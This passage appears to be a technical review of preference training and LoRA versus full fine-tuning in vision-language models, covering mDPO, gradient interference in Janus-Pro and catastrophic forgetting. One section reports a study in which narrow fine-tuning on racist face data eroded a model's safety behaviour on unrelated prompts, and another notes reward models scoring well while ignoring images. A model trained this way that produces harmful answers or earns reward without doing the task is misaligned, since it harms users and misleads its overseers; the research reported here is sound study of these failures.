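The DPO loss falls if either bracket grows. If preferred answers tend to be longer, more cautious or more plausible, the model can increase the first bracket without using the image any better. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) describes this problem for models that read microscope slides. The question alone can make one answer more likely than the other, so the loss can fall even if the model doesn't use the tissue on the slide.

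In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found early evidence of the problem. They used LoRA to train Bunny, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs about images, then repeated the run with the same questions and answers but no images. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades answers to questions about images, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

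This shows that the images in the training data added little to the score. It doesn't prove that ordinary DPO ignored them, because two models can get the same score for different reasons. Ordinary DPO also improved little as the number of pairs grew.

Their remedy, mDPO, adds a second comparison in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. The original image is $m_w$, and $m_l$ is a random crop that lacks some of the information needed for the answer. The added loss is

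$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\{h(y_w, m_w) - h(y_w, m_l)\}\big),$$

where $h(y_w, m)$ is the log-ratio of the preferred answer given image $m$. Since both terms contain the same question and answer, the text-only part is $a(y_w) - a(y_w) = 0$. The model can lower this loss only by responding to a difference between the images, though it might respond to the cropping itself and not to the missing content. mDPO also includes an anchor like the one in Yang and colleagues' method.

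These results can be checked against a later study, *LPOI* (Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim, 2025), which trained three models with both DPO and mDPO, again with LoRA, and compared these methods with a new one. The table shows the percentage of MMHalBench answers that contained something invented.

| Study | Model | Before training | After DPO | After mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Bunny 3B | 58 | 56 | 42 |
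| Wang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 57 | 65 | 54 |
| Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 65 | 69 | 59 |
| Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 13B | 64 | 61 | 57 |
| Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | Idefics2 8B | 43 | 45 | 40 |

mDPO did better than DPO in every row. Ordinary DPO increased the share of invented answers in three of the five, including both tests of LLaVA-1.5 7B. Most of the increases are small, however. MMHalBench has only 96 questions, so two percentage points correspond to about two answers. On a separate test of image descriptions, DPO reduced the share with invented objects for all three models in the later study, from 49.7% to 42.3% for LLaVA-1.5 7B. It didn't make the models worse at describing images in general.

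After DPO, Bunny's overall grade on MMHalBench rose from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, but its grade fell from 3.92 to 3.25 on questions about object attributes and from 2.17 to 1.42 on comparisons. With mDPO, the attribute grade fell further, to 3.08, while the comparison grade recovered to 2.00. Each category has only 12 questions, so two or three bad answers could account for each fall. The largest gain was on questions with false premises, where Bunny's grade rose from 0.83 to 1.50 with DPO and to 4.17 with mDPO. In these questions the text contradicts the image, as in Zhang and colleagues' inputs, and learning from pairs of images seems to have prepared the model for them.

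mDPO had a cost as well. In Bunny's image descriptions, the share of the objects present that it mentioned fell from 75.6% to 67.4%, compared with 74.1% after DPO. Some of the reduction in invented details may therefore come from saying less.

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) also supports training on differences between images. One version of DPO damaged the image through edits, blurring or pixelation while keeping the question and answer fixed. Another varied the answer for the same image. The version with damaged images scored highest on every measure in the comparison.

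RLHF can have the same weakness, because its reward model learns from preference data. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) describes reward models trained on preferences about images and text. When the test examples resembled the training data, these models scored about as well with the images removed. They did poorly on new kinds of data where the text no longer predicted the answer. A language model trained with such a reward model could earn high scores without using the image.

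A model that learns nothing from the images in its preference data may still retain its earlier ability to use images. To detect forgetting, researchers would need to measure how much an image improves the model's answers before and after training. A smaller improvement after training would show that training had weakened the model's use of images. Neither the mDPO study nor its later test included this comparison.

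### When answering questions and generating images share weights

Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, used DPO and rank-64 LoRA to test whether understanding and generation interfere with each other in Janus-Pro, a unified multimodal model. When Janus-Pro generates a picture, its backbone outputs 576 image tokens, one for each cell of a 24-by-24 grid, and a decoder turns them into pixels.

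The researchers made 1,300 preference pairs for understanding by having the model answer questions about photographs and scoring the answers against human captions. For generation, they made 288 pairs in which a real photograph was preferred to the picture Janus-Pro generated from the same caption.

#### Direction and size of the gradients

Interference could arise if the gradients of the DPO loss for understanding and generation point in opposite directions, or if one is so large that it outweighs the other. The cosine of the angle between the gradients is −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are orthogonal. Over 200 samples, the 7-billion-parameter model's average cosine was −0.0001.

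Gradients from single pairs are noisy, which pushes cosines toward zero. Even two consecutive understanding pairs had an average cosine of only 0.04, and two generation pairs 0.006. Dividing by the geometric mean of these two numbers, about 0.016, roughly corrects for the noise. The corrected cosine between the average directions of the two tasks is −0.006, which is still very close to orthogonal. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average cosine before correction was −0.003. If its gradients were equally noisy, the corrected value would be about −0.19, a mild opposition.

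The gradients differed much more in size. At 7B, the understanding gradient was on average 0.073 times as long as the generation gradient, or about one fourteenth. Most of the difference probably comes from the number of tokens, since an image has 576 and a written answer averages only about 65. If gradient size grows in proportion to the number of tokens, the generation gradient would be $576/65 \approx 9$ times as long. Rao and Rachuri suggest that individual image tokens also have larger gradients, which would account for the rest.

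If we set the length of $g_G$ to 1, understanding's share of the summed lengths is

$$\frac{\|g_U\|}{\|g_U\| + \|g_G\|} = \frac{0.073}{0.073 + 1} \approx 0.07.$$

One remedy is to weight the two losses so that both gradients contribute equally. The weight for understanding is then

$$w_U = \frac{\|g_G\|}{\|g_U\| + \|g_G\|} = \frac{1}{1.073} \approx 0.93,$$

and the weight for generation is 0.07. The weighted lengths match, since $0.93 \times 0.073$ and $0.07 \times 1$ are both about 0.07. During training, the weights that the researchers recalculated every 50 steps settled at these values. The token counts alone give a similar answer: for a written answer of 50 tokens, $576/(576+50) = 0.92$.

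#### What happened to the two abilities

The table shows changes from the untrained model, averaged over three training runs. The understanding score counts how many facts from human captions appear in the model's answer, up to six. The image score uses CLIP to measure how well a generated picture matches its prompt. The starting scores were 2.49 and 26.87 at 7B, and 2.57 and 25.10 at 1B.

| Training | 7B: understanding | 7B: images | 1B: understanding | 1B: images |
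|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding pairs only | +0.26 | −0.05 | +0.38 | −0.25 |
| Generation pairs only | +0.01 | −0.13 | −0.01 | −0.97 |
| Both, equal weights | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.15 | −0.46 |
| Both, weights from gradient sizes | +0.01 | +0.15 | +0.18 | −0.71 |
| Both, weights from token counts | +0.04 | −0.18 | +0.17 | −0.69 |
| Both, fixed weight of 0.93 | +0.03 | −0.13 | +0.16 | −0.65 |

At 7B, training on understanding alone improved the understanding score (p = 0.005, uncorrected for multiple comparisons), though about 42% of the gain came from longer answers. Training on both tasks with equal weights erased the gain. Balancing the gradients left gains of 0.01 to 0.04, none statistically significant.

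Joint training stopped the model from learning something new. It did not make the model forget, since none of the 7B scores in the table fell significantly below the starting model's.

The difference in gradient size, to which Rao and Rachuri attribute the lost gain, is probably only part of the explanation. In plain gradient descent, an orthogonal generation gradient would not reduce the step toward better understanding. It can here because the AdamW optimizer rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients, and because the researchers capped the gradient's total length. If every step had a fixed length, understanding would get about 7% of the movement it gets when trained alone, and balancing would raise this to about 71%. But balancing recovered at most 0.04 of the 0.26 points.

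The training losses also suggest that balancing didn't restore learning. The run with a fixed weight of 0.93 ended at a combined loss of 0.578. If its generation loss stayed near 0.69, as it did in training on generation alone, its understanding loss must have been about 0.57, compared with 0.219 after training on understanding alone. Noise may be part of the reason, since balancing makes the generation gradients as large as the understanding gradients but no more consistent from one pair to the next.

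#### Did either task damage the other?

The runs trained on a single kind of pair test most directly for cross-modal forgetting, in which training in one modality damages an ability in another. Training on written answers barely changed the pictures at 7B and lowered the image score by 0.25 at 1B. If scores vary as much from picture to picture at 1B as they do at 7B, the standard error of that difference is about 0.3, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

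Training on pictures had almost no effect on understanding, but the 7B result is weak evidence because the model barely changed during this training. The generation loss ended at 0.691, barely below its starting value of $\ln 2$. The average KL divergence from the reference model was 0.041 for a whole picture, compared with 3.84 for a written answer after training on understanding.

Rao and Rachuri think the generation loss stayed near $\ln 2$ because the quality of a picture depends on all its tokens together, while DPO scores them one at a time. DPO would then barely distinguish good pictures from bad ones. They got the same result with 153 pairs in which Janus-Pro had generated both pictures. But they used very small training sets and did not try larger ones or full fine-tuning, so other explanations remain possible.

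After training on generation pairs, the 1B model's image score fell by 0.97, about three times the estimated standard error, so preference training damaged the ability it was meant to improve. Each balanced run lowered the score by about 0.7, compared with 0.46 for equal weights. The researchers suggest that balancing strengthens the understanding gradient and so disturbs the small backbone more. This explanation doesn't fit well with the run on understanding alone, which gave that gradient full weight and lowered the score by only 0.25.

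These results come from one family of models, which uses separate encoders for reading and generating images. The researchers expect more direct conflict in models such as Chameleon, where the two tasks are more closely coupled.

### Which conflicts have caused forgetting?

The evidence is strongest for mismatched training data, but it comes from supervised fine-tuning, where training on narrow image tasks has lowered scores on other tasks. In the one study that measured text skills, training on preference pairs about images did not lower them. Training on contradictory inputs severely damaged one of five models, but there was no control run on ordinary questions, so we can't say that the contradictions were responsible. Competition for shared weights prevented a 7B model from learning new preferences and may have damaged image generation in a 1B model, but neither model clearly lost an ability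 in one modality because of training in the other.

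## Does LoRA forget less than full fine-tuning?

In most direct comparisons, models trained with LoRA forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones, sometimes much less. But full fine-tuning can cause just as little forgetting if the learning rate is low enough, so at least part of LoRA's advantage comes from changing the model less during training. None of the comparisons of forgetting below used preference data, and only some used models that handle images.

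### What a low rank restrains

For an input $x$, LoRA's correction changes the output of a weight matrix by

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B\,(Ax).$$

The vector $Ax$ has only $r$ entries, so at rank 16 the adapter reduces an input of 4,096 numbers to 16, and its correction depends only on those 16. If they are all zero for an input from an old task, the output does not change. A low rank can protect old abilities in this way, but it does not limit the size of the correction, because doubling $B$ doubles the correction without changing the rank.

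Changing a weight matrix along a single direction is enough to change a model's behavior. Suppose a matrix turns 4,096 features into scores for 4,096 tokens, and every input has a component of length 50 in the same direction. A rank-1 correction of size 0.1 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) along that direction can raise one token's score by $0.1 \times 50 = 5$. This multiplies the token's odds by $e^5 \approx 148$ and raises its probability from 1% to 60%. If a typical entry of the original matrix is 0.02, the matrix has a size of about 82, so the correction is about a thousandth as large. An adapter could learn a habit, such as answering every question with a number, through a change this small.

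Full fine-tuning normally changes the weights in many more directions than LoRA does. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained all the weights of Llama 2 7B, a text-only model, on Python code and analyzed how each weight matrix had changed. Capturing 90% of the change took 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA rank allows, and the number grew as training continued. Some of these directions may not be useful, since adding a little random noise to a matrix produces a similar spread. A low-rank change that works equally well might exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't find it.

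### Code and mathematics in text-only models

Biderman and colleagues also compared how much a model learns and forgets under LoRA and full fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 7B on code or mathematics, either by further pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens or by SFT on question-and-answer pairs for up to 16 passes. They tried LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 and tuned the learning rate for each method. They measured forgetting by the model's average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

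| Training | New subject, full | New subject, LoRA | Old tests, full | Old tests, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| SFT on code | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| SFT on mathematics | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The new-subject columns show each method's best score, while the old-test scores often come from later in training. LoRA's rank is 256 except for the old-test score after SFT on code, where it is 64.

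In the paper, LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning was clearer on code than on mathematics. After SFT on code, LoRA at rank 256 wrote programs as well as the fully trained model and had forgotten less. In mathematics, it forgot almost as much as the fully trained model, and full fine-tuning gave a slightly better combination of learning and forgetting. Lower ranks forgot less but also learned less. After four passes through the code questions, rank 16 scored 35.8%, rank 64 scored 41.7% and rank 256 scored 49.8%.

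In a smaller experiment, Biderman and colleagues used a broad mixture of conversations and other tasks, closer in range to a general preference dataset. LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality, even at lower ranks, and had forgotten less after six passes through the data.

The same study also tested full fine-tuning restrained by weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, or by dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. With either method, the model forgot about as much as it did with ordinary full fine-tuning. LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as either and forgot less.

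But they didn't test whether a lower learning rate would reduce forgetting. They used the rate at which each method learned the new subject best. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) compared the two methods over a range of rates, also on text-only models. When it compared them only at their best rates, it reproduced the earlier result that LoRA learns less and forgets less. At lower rates, full fine-tuning also learned less and forgot less, and the researchers could always find a fully fine-tuned model that learned more and forgot less than LoRA. In their GPT-2 experiments, both methods used the same optimizer as the model's pretraining. Full fine-tuning may have a smaller advantage with a different optimizer.

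### The learning rate in a vision-language model

*Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a vision-language model, using SFT and no preference data. The training questions were made from ImageNet, which has more than a million labeled photographs. Each question asked which of four kinds of object a photograph showed, and CLIP had rated the wrong options as similar to the image. Before training, the model answered 80.1% of these questions correctly.

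The tests varied the images and the questions separately:

- Familiar questions about unfamiliar images asked the model to name flowers, cars and other objects from different collections.
- Unfamiliar questions about unfamiliar images came from MMMU and VMCBench, two broad multiple-choice benchmarks.
- Unfamiliar questions about familiar images asked for facts about the objects in ImageNet photographs, such as where a species lives.

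In this study, full fine-tuning updated every weight in the language backbone and left the image encoder and projector frozen. LoRA trained rank-8 adapters on the same backbone. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet questions after one pass through the data, followed by the change from the original model in percentage points.

| Training | Learning rate | ImageNet questions | Familiar questions, unfamiliar images | Unfamiliar questions, unfamiliar images |
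|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 91.56 | −16.56 | −33.64 |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 91.08 | +0.46 | −2.97 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.000001 | 91.37 | +1.06 | −1.51 |

The paper labels the fourth column as unfamiliar questions about familiar images, which seems to be a mistake, so the heading here is different. Elsewhere in the paper, accuracy on familiar questions about unfamiliar images rises from 86.80% to 87.87%, which matches the column's +1.06 apart from rounding, while accuracy on unfamiliar questions about familiar images falls by 10.40 points. The paper's heading is the same in the March 2026 version and an earlier version, *Fine-tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*.

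All three models learned the new task almost equally well. LoRA prevented more than 30 points of forgetting compared with the first run. Lowering the learning rate of full fine-tuning by a factor of ten prevented slightly more, and it lowered the score on the ImageNet questions by only 0.19 points. Comparing LoRA only with the first run would therefore overstate its advantage over full fine-tuning.

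LoRA's learning rate applies to $A$ and $B$ and not to the weights themselves, so a rate of 0.0001 for LoRA is not a hundred times as aggressive as 0.000001 for full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA works best with a rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also used a tenfold difference in its experiments on operating software. Li, Zhang and colleagues report only one rate for LoRA, so their results don't show how much it would forget at a higher rate, or whether a lower one would have removed the remaining loss.

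The worst result, a fall of 33.64 points, may also overstate how much the model forgot. It left accuracy on unfamiliar questions about unfamiliar images at about 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But the same model still named unfamiliar objects correctly about 70% of the time, so it probably had more trouble with unfamiliar questions than with unfamiliar images.

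The low learning rate also limited forgetting in other models. Full fine-tuning at 0.000001 raised accuracy on unfamiliar questions about unfamiliar images by 0.05 points in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and lowered it by 3.72 points in LLaVA-1.5 7B. The low rate also limited forgetting when the 3B model had much more to learn. Training on microscope images of blood cells raised its accuracy on that task from 18.2% to 84.3% and lowered its general score by only 0.6 points.

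However, these training runs were long. One pass through ImageNet took 80,000 steps, enough for even a low learning rate to have an effect, whereas many preference datasets have only a few thousand pairs. When Li, Zhang and colleagues used 0.25% of the ImageNet data, about 3,200 questions, full fine-tuning improved accuracy by only about two points at either learning rate. Their experiments therefore don't show whether a low rate can teach a model enough from a small dataset.

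### Is LoRA only a more cautious way to train?

If LoRA reduces forgetting only by making training gentler, it should forget as much as full fine-tuning when both have learned equally well and neither uses an unnecessarily high learning rate. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found nearly equal forgetting in Qwen2.5 1.5B, a text-only model, with LoRA at rank 16 and the same learning rate for both methods. Across four tests combined, full fine-tuning corrected 549 wrong answers and spoiled 703 right ones, while LoRA corrected 551 and spoiled 705. LoRA forgot slightly more on some of the tests and slightly less on others.

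A high learning rate can also make LoRA forget more. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other adapter methods in twelve settings covering mathematics, coding and the generation of cat pictures. LoRA forgot least in nine of them, but in one setting with a small Qwen adapter, the selection procedure gave LoRA an unusually high learning rate and it forgot the most. The large losses after LLaVA's SFT run at rank 128 fit this pattern, since that run also used a high learning rate.

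*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides the best evidence that LoRA does more than slow training down. After training on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, full fine-tuning reached 97.2% on the new task and LoRA reached 95.2%. But LoRA retained 86.4% of the model's accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 41.2% for full fine-tuning. The study used no preference data, and CLIP doesn't generate text.

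The difference in learning rates doesn't easily explain this gap. The researchers tried four rates for each method, and full fine-tuning retained only 55.0% even at the lowest. A lower rate might have retained more, and some of the gap may be due to LoRA scoring two points lower on the new task. Results also varied between datasets. On traffic signs, LoRA reached only 80.8% on the new task, lower than full fine-tuning.

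A recurring alternative explanation is that LoRA forgets less because it learns less. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), for instance, a text-only model forgot 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning, but LoRA's final average accuracy across all tasks was lower, at 59.5% against 64.5%.

*Efficient Multimodal Planning Agent for Visual Question-Answering* (2026) provides evidence in LoRA's favor. It used LoRA and full fine-tuning to train vision-language models to decide what extra information to look up before answering a question about an image. Both methods taught this task about equally well. The LoRA model could still answer ordinary questions about images, but the fully fine-tuned model no longer responded to them properly. The researchers suspect that full fine-tuning tied the model too closely to the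 planning instructions. If so, this may be another case of a model applying its new task where it doesn't belong, and a lower learning rate might have prevented it.

### When the model stops reading the question

In the ImageNet experiment, neither LoRA nor a low learning rate kept the models from getting worse at unfamiliar questions about familiar images. With full fine-tuning at the low rate, accuracy on these questions fell from 53.35% to 42.95%, and it also fell with LoRA. The drop with full fine-tuning was surprising because the same model lost only 1.51 points when both the images and the questions were unfamiliar.

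Li, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to name the object whenever it saw an ImageNet-style photograph, whatever the question asked. To test this, they replaced one wrong option in each question with the object's name. A model with this habit might choose the bird's name even when asked where the bird lives. They ran the test on the model from full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.000001, not on the LoRA model.

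| Model | Accuracy with the original options | Accuracy with the object's name among the options |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.25 | 42.05 |
| After training | 42.95 | 5.55 |

(The paper gives the starting accuracy as both 53.35% and 53.25%.)

A model that had forgotten the facts and guessed among four options would be right about 25% of the time. A score of 5.55% means the trained model was consistently choosing a wrong option, and the researchers found that it now picked the object's name much more often. The original options did not include that name, so the test doesn't prove that ignoring the question caused the whole 10.4-point fall. The model may also have lost some knowledge.

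The LLaVA model that called an airplane "8" had a similar habit, although Zhai and colleagues had trained it with an adapter. A low rank probably does little to stop a model from learning such a simple habit. Training on only one kind of question also doesn't teach the model to use the question's wording.

More varied training data helped. Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the ImageNet examples with data from one of three other sources. Questions asking for the names of flowers helped only slightly, probably because they called for the same kind of answer as ImageNet. Questions about text on book covers helped more, and LLaVA's broad collection of image instructions helped most. With the LLaVA data, ImageNet accuracy stayed within about one point of that of the model trained on ImageNet alone. Raising the LLaVA share from half to 70% did not further improve results on the factual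 questions.

The added data only had to show the model that different questions about images call for different answers, and did not have to contain ImageNet photographs. This suggests that preference training on a dataset with a single kind of prompt, such as a request to describe the picture, could teach a model to ignore other requests, even when only a small adapter is trained.

### Higher ranks and lost safety behavior

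New training can also damage a model's earlier safety training. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, studied how this damage depends on LoRA's rank, which they varied from 8 to 256. They used SFT to train Gemma 3 4B, a vision-language model, on 1,500 photographs of faces paired with prejudiced questions and racist answers. They did not test full fine-tuning or use preference data.

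Gulati and Raval then tested the model on 250 ordinary questions about images and 150 text-only prompts, none of them about the training topic. For each one, they had another model score three answers from 0 to 100 for harmful or otherwise misaligned content, and kept the worst score.

| Model | Questions about images | Text-only prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 8 | 39.12 | 1.19 |
| Rank 128 | 70.71 | 41.19 |
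| Rank 256 | 71.38 | – |

Even at rank 8, training on one topic damaged the model's answers on others. Testing with text-only prompts would have missed almost all of this damage. Before training, the model scored 1.37 on image questions, where higher scores are worse. Keeping the worst of three answers raises the scores, but the pattern was the same with averages, and the average score on image questions at rank 128 was 55.23.

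The rank 8 figure should be treated with caution because Gulati and Raval give the same result, 39.12 with an error of 1.51, for a model trained on data that was only 10% harmful. They otherwise used rank 128 for that series of experiments, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. The text-only scores still support the conclusion that higher ranks did more damage.

It isn't clear that the additional directions were responsible, because a higher rank also made the training steps larger. At the first step, AdamW, the optimizer they used, changes each weight in $B$ by about the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient. After a step on a single example with input $x$, each coordinate of the matrix's output for that example shifts by about

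$$\eta\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}|a_i \cdot x|,$$

where $a_i$ is the $i$-th row of $A$. The sum has $r$ terms, so it grows roughly in proportion to the rank. Keeping $\alpha$ fixed would cancel this growth, but Gulati and Raval set $\alpha$ equal to $r$ and used the same learning rate throughout. Their rank-256 model therefore began with shifts about 32 times as large as those of the rank-8 model. To separate the two effects, they would need to tune the learning rate at each rank and compare models that had learned the training task equally well.

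Their analysis of the model's internal activity suggests that a low rank offers little protection against this kind of harm. When the trained model gave harmful answers, ten directions accounted for 60–70% of the variation in its activity. However, they analyzed the trained model's activity, not how it differed from the original model's, so harmless answers might show a similar concentration.

A second round of LoRA training, on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated subject, restored some of the safe behavior. It reduced the rank-128 model's score on image questions from 70.71 to 40.79, still far above the starting score.

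### Comparisons closer to preference training

Other comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning use training closer to RLHF or DPO, but they measure how well the model learned rather than what it forgot. In *NeMo-Aligner*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied SteerLM, a form of SFT, to the text-only Llama 2 70B. The model scored 7.43 on MT-Bench with LoRA and 7.54 with full fine-tuning, a difference within the test's usual noise. LoRA reduced the minimum number of processors needed from 32 to 8.

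*GuirlVG* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL to find items on a screen. The training rewarded correct positions and used no preference data. LoRA reached 87.4% on the new task and full fine-tuning 87.5%, but each full fine-tuning step took 26 times as long. Full fine-tuning was also unstable until the researchers lowered its learning rate to 0.000001, the same rate that prevented most forgetting in the ImageNet experiment. Lowering the rate for stability may therefore also reduce forgetting.

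A non-exhaustive search found no study that trained a multimodal model with DPO, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and also tested general ability. Cost is one likely reason, and many multimodal preference studies simply use LoRA. For example, *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) used it at rank 128 for both the initial SFT and the preference training that followed.

The results from SFT may not carry over to DPO. That study used a learning rate of 0.000005 for preference training, a twentieth of the rate at which LoRA lost three points in the ImageNet experiment. The loss functions differ too much for the rates to be strictly comparable, but with such small steps and only one pass through the data, LoRA may forget little for reasons unrelated to its rank.

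## Do adapters prevent forgetting or only delay it?

Adapters do not reliably prevent forgetting. Models trained once with LoRA have often kept nearly all their old abilities, but several lost them in a second round of training. One study trained a small text-only model on six tasks in a row, without preference data, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. The two methods performed equally at first, but LoRA then lost the earlier tasks faster. The multimodal studies of repeated training below did not test full fine-tuning, so they show that adapters can fail, but not whether full fine-tuning would have done better.

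### How to tell reduction from delay

Suppose a fully fine-tuned model loses 8 points on old tests after 1,000 training steps, and a LoRA model loses only 2. If the LoRA model has also learned much less, further training may bring both its learning and its forgetting up to the level of the fully fine-tuned model. In that case, the adapter has only delayed forgetting by slowing learning.

Let $F(t)$ be the loss of old abilities after $t$ steps. Pure delay means that

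$$F_{\text{LoRA}}(t) = F_{\text{full}}(t/c)$$

for some number $c$ greater than 1. With $c = 4$, the LoRA model in the example loses its 8 points after 4,000 steps. Reduction, by contrast, means that LoRA's advantage holds at equal learning and lasts however long training runs.

Results can fall between prevention and delay. A model trained with an adapter might forget less than a fully fine-tuned model that has learned the new task equally well, then lose that advantage in the next stage of training. Experiments therefore need to compare the two methods at equal levels of learning, test old abilities repeatedly and continue through several stages. Biderman and colleagues compared them at equal levels of learning on code, but trained each model on only one subject.

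Equal learning also matters in theory. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) analyzes a simplified setting in which a regularization penalty keeps the adapter small. It measures both learning and forgetting by the margin, which is how clearly the model separates right answers from wrong ones. Weakening the penalty raises the margin on the new data, but it also enlarges the adapter relative to the original weights and lowers the margin on the old data.

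### What switching an adapter off can undo

After one stage of training, switching off a separate adapter recovers the base model exactly. After several stages, what a developer can recover depends on how they handled the adapter between stages.

| What the developer did | What remains when the latest adapter is off |
|---|---|
| Trained one adapter in both stages | The base model, without either stage |
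| Merged the first adapter into the weights, then trained a new one | The model as it was after stage one |
| Merged both adapters into the weights | The model after both stages, since there is no adapter left to switch off |
| Froze the first adapter and added a second | The model as it was after stage one |

A developer who trains one adapter throughout can return to stage one only if they saved a copy of the adapter when that stage ended. These copies take little storage. But restoring one also removes whatever the model learned later, so the developer still doesn't have a model with both sets of abilities.

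The same issue affects the reference model in DPO. Many teams save memory by using the base model, with the adapter off, as the reference. If a second stage continues training the same adapter, this reference lacks what the model learned in stage one. Penalizing the model for moving away from the reference then does nothing to preserve that learning, and may push the model to unlearn it.

### Six tasks in a row

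Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, ran the most direct test of whether adapters reduce forgetting or only delay it. They trained RoBERTa, a small text-only model, on classification tasks and measured forgetting by how well it still predicted missing words in text like its pretraining data. After training on a single task, the LoRA models had learned as well as the fully fine-tuned models and forgotten less. This first result suggests that LoRA does reduce forgetting.

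They then trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence. After each task, they merged the adapter into the weights and started a new one. LoRA and full fine-tuning performed equally well on the first task, but as training continued, LoRA's performance on earlier tasks fell much faster. This happened at every rank they tried, and the lowest ranks did worst.

The model's internal features had become less useful for the earlier tasks. A change in answer format can't easily explain the decline, because before testing each task, the researchers retrained the small output layer that turns these features into labels.

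To explain the reversal, Shuttleworth and colleagues looked at the directions in which each weight matrix acts. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

where each term measures how much of the input lies along $v_i$ and adds that amount, multiplied by the strength $\sigma_i$, along $u_i$. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest existing terms. LoRA often added strong new ones, whose directions had little similarity to any in the original matrix. The researchers call these "intruder dimensions". Across LoRA runs on one task with different learning rates and lengths of training, models with more intruder dimensions forgot more (rank correlation 0.97).

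They also tested whether the intruders cause forgetting. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics with rank-256 LoRA, they reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. When they weakened original directions of similar strength instead, forgetting increased. In the six-task experiment, each task added its own intruders, so the damage could build up.

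With RoBERTa, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning at first but more later, which is worse than only delaying forgetting. In the same study, LoRA forgot more even on a single task when the learning rate was high, so a lower rate might have kept its advantage for longer. The experiment used no images or preference data, and RoBERTa is far smaller than current vision-language models.

### Welsh, anime and medicine in one unified model

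In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro 7B, the unified multimodal model that Rao and Rachuri also studied. They used supervised training with LoRA, without preference data or a full fine-tuning comparison.

They chose material that the model handled poorly, so that training would have to change it. One choice was Welsh, from Wikipedia. They measured learning by perplexity, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

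$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big).$$

One LoRA run at rank 32 cut Welsh perplexity from 40.7 to 9.56. A perplexity of 40 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 40 on average (a geometric mean), so lower is better. The test articles came from the same source as the training articles, so the model may have learned the style of Welsh Wikipedia as well as the language.

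The run caused no measurable loss on general knowledge or questions about images, and the pictures the model generated hardly changed. Other single runs gave similar results at ranks from 2 to 64. The only hints of damage were small drops on image questions after the most demanding runs. For example, training on line sketches lowered the total score on MME, a broad set of yes-or-no questions about images, from 1,785 to 1,713, with a standard error of about 31 on each score.

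#### What two more runs did

The researchers then continued training the same adapter, in a second run to generate anime-style images and in a third on medical abstracts. They also tried the reverse order, with medicine first and Welsh last. In the table, the first three columns of results are perplexities. "Knowledge" is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and "objects" is accuracy on POPE.

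| Training so far | Welsh | Medical text | General English | Knowledge | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 12.8 | 13.71 | 48.1 | 87.5 |
| Welsh | 9.56 | 12.07 | 12.16 | 47.7 | 87.0 |
| Welsh, images | 4,634 | 140.2 | 229.8 | 47.2 | 87.3 |
| Welsh, images, medicine | 40.80 | 8.67 | 12.14 | 47.7 | 87.3 |
| Medicine | 40.77 | 8.67 | 11.87 | 48.1 | 86.8 |
| Medicine, images | 279,441 | 13,513 | 1,950 | 44.0 | 81.9 |
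| Medicine, images, Welsh | 9.64 | 10.91 | 12.37 | 46.5 | 87.3 |

The image run ruined the model's text in both orders. The same kind of run on the base model had barely changed English perplexity, from 13.71 to 13.78. On top of the Welsh adapter, it left the model far worse at Welsh than if it had never been trained on the language. When given an English sentence to continue, the model produced only blank space.

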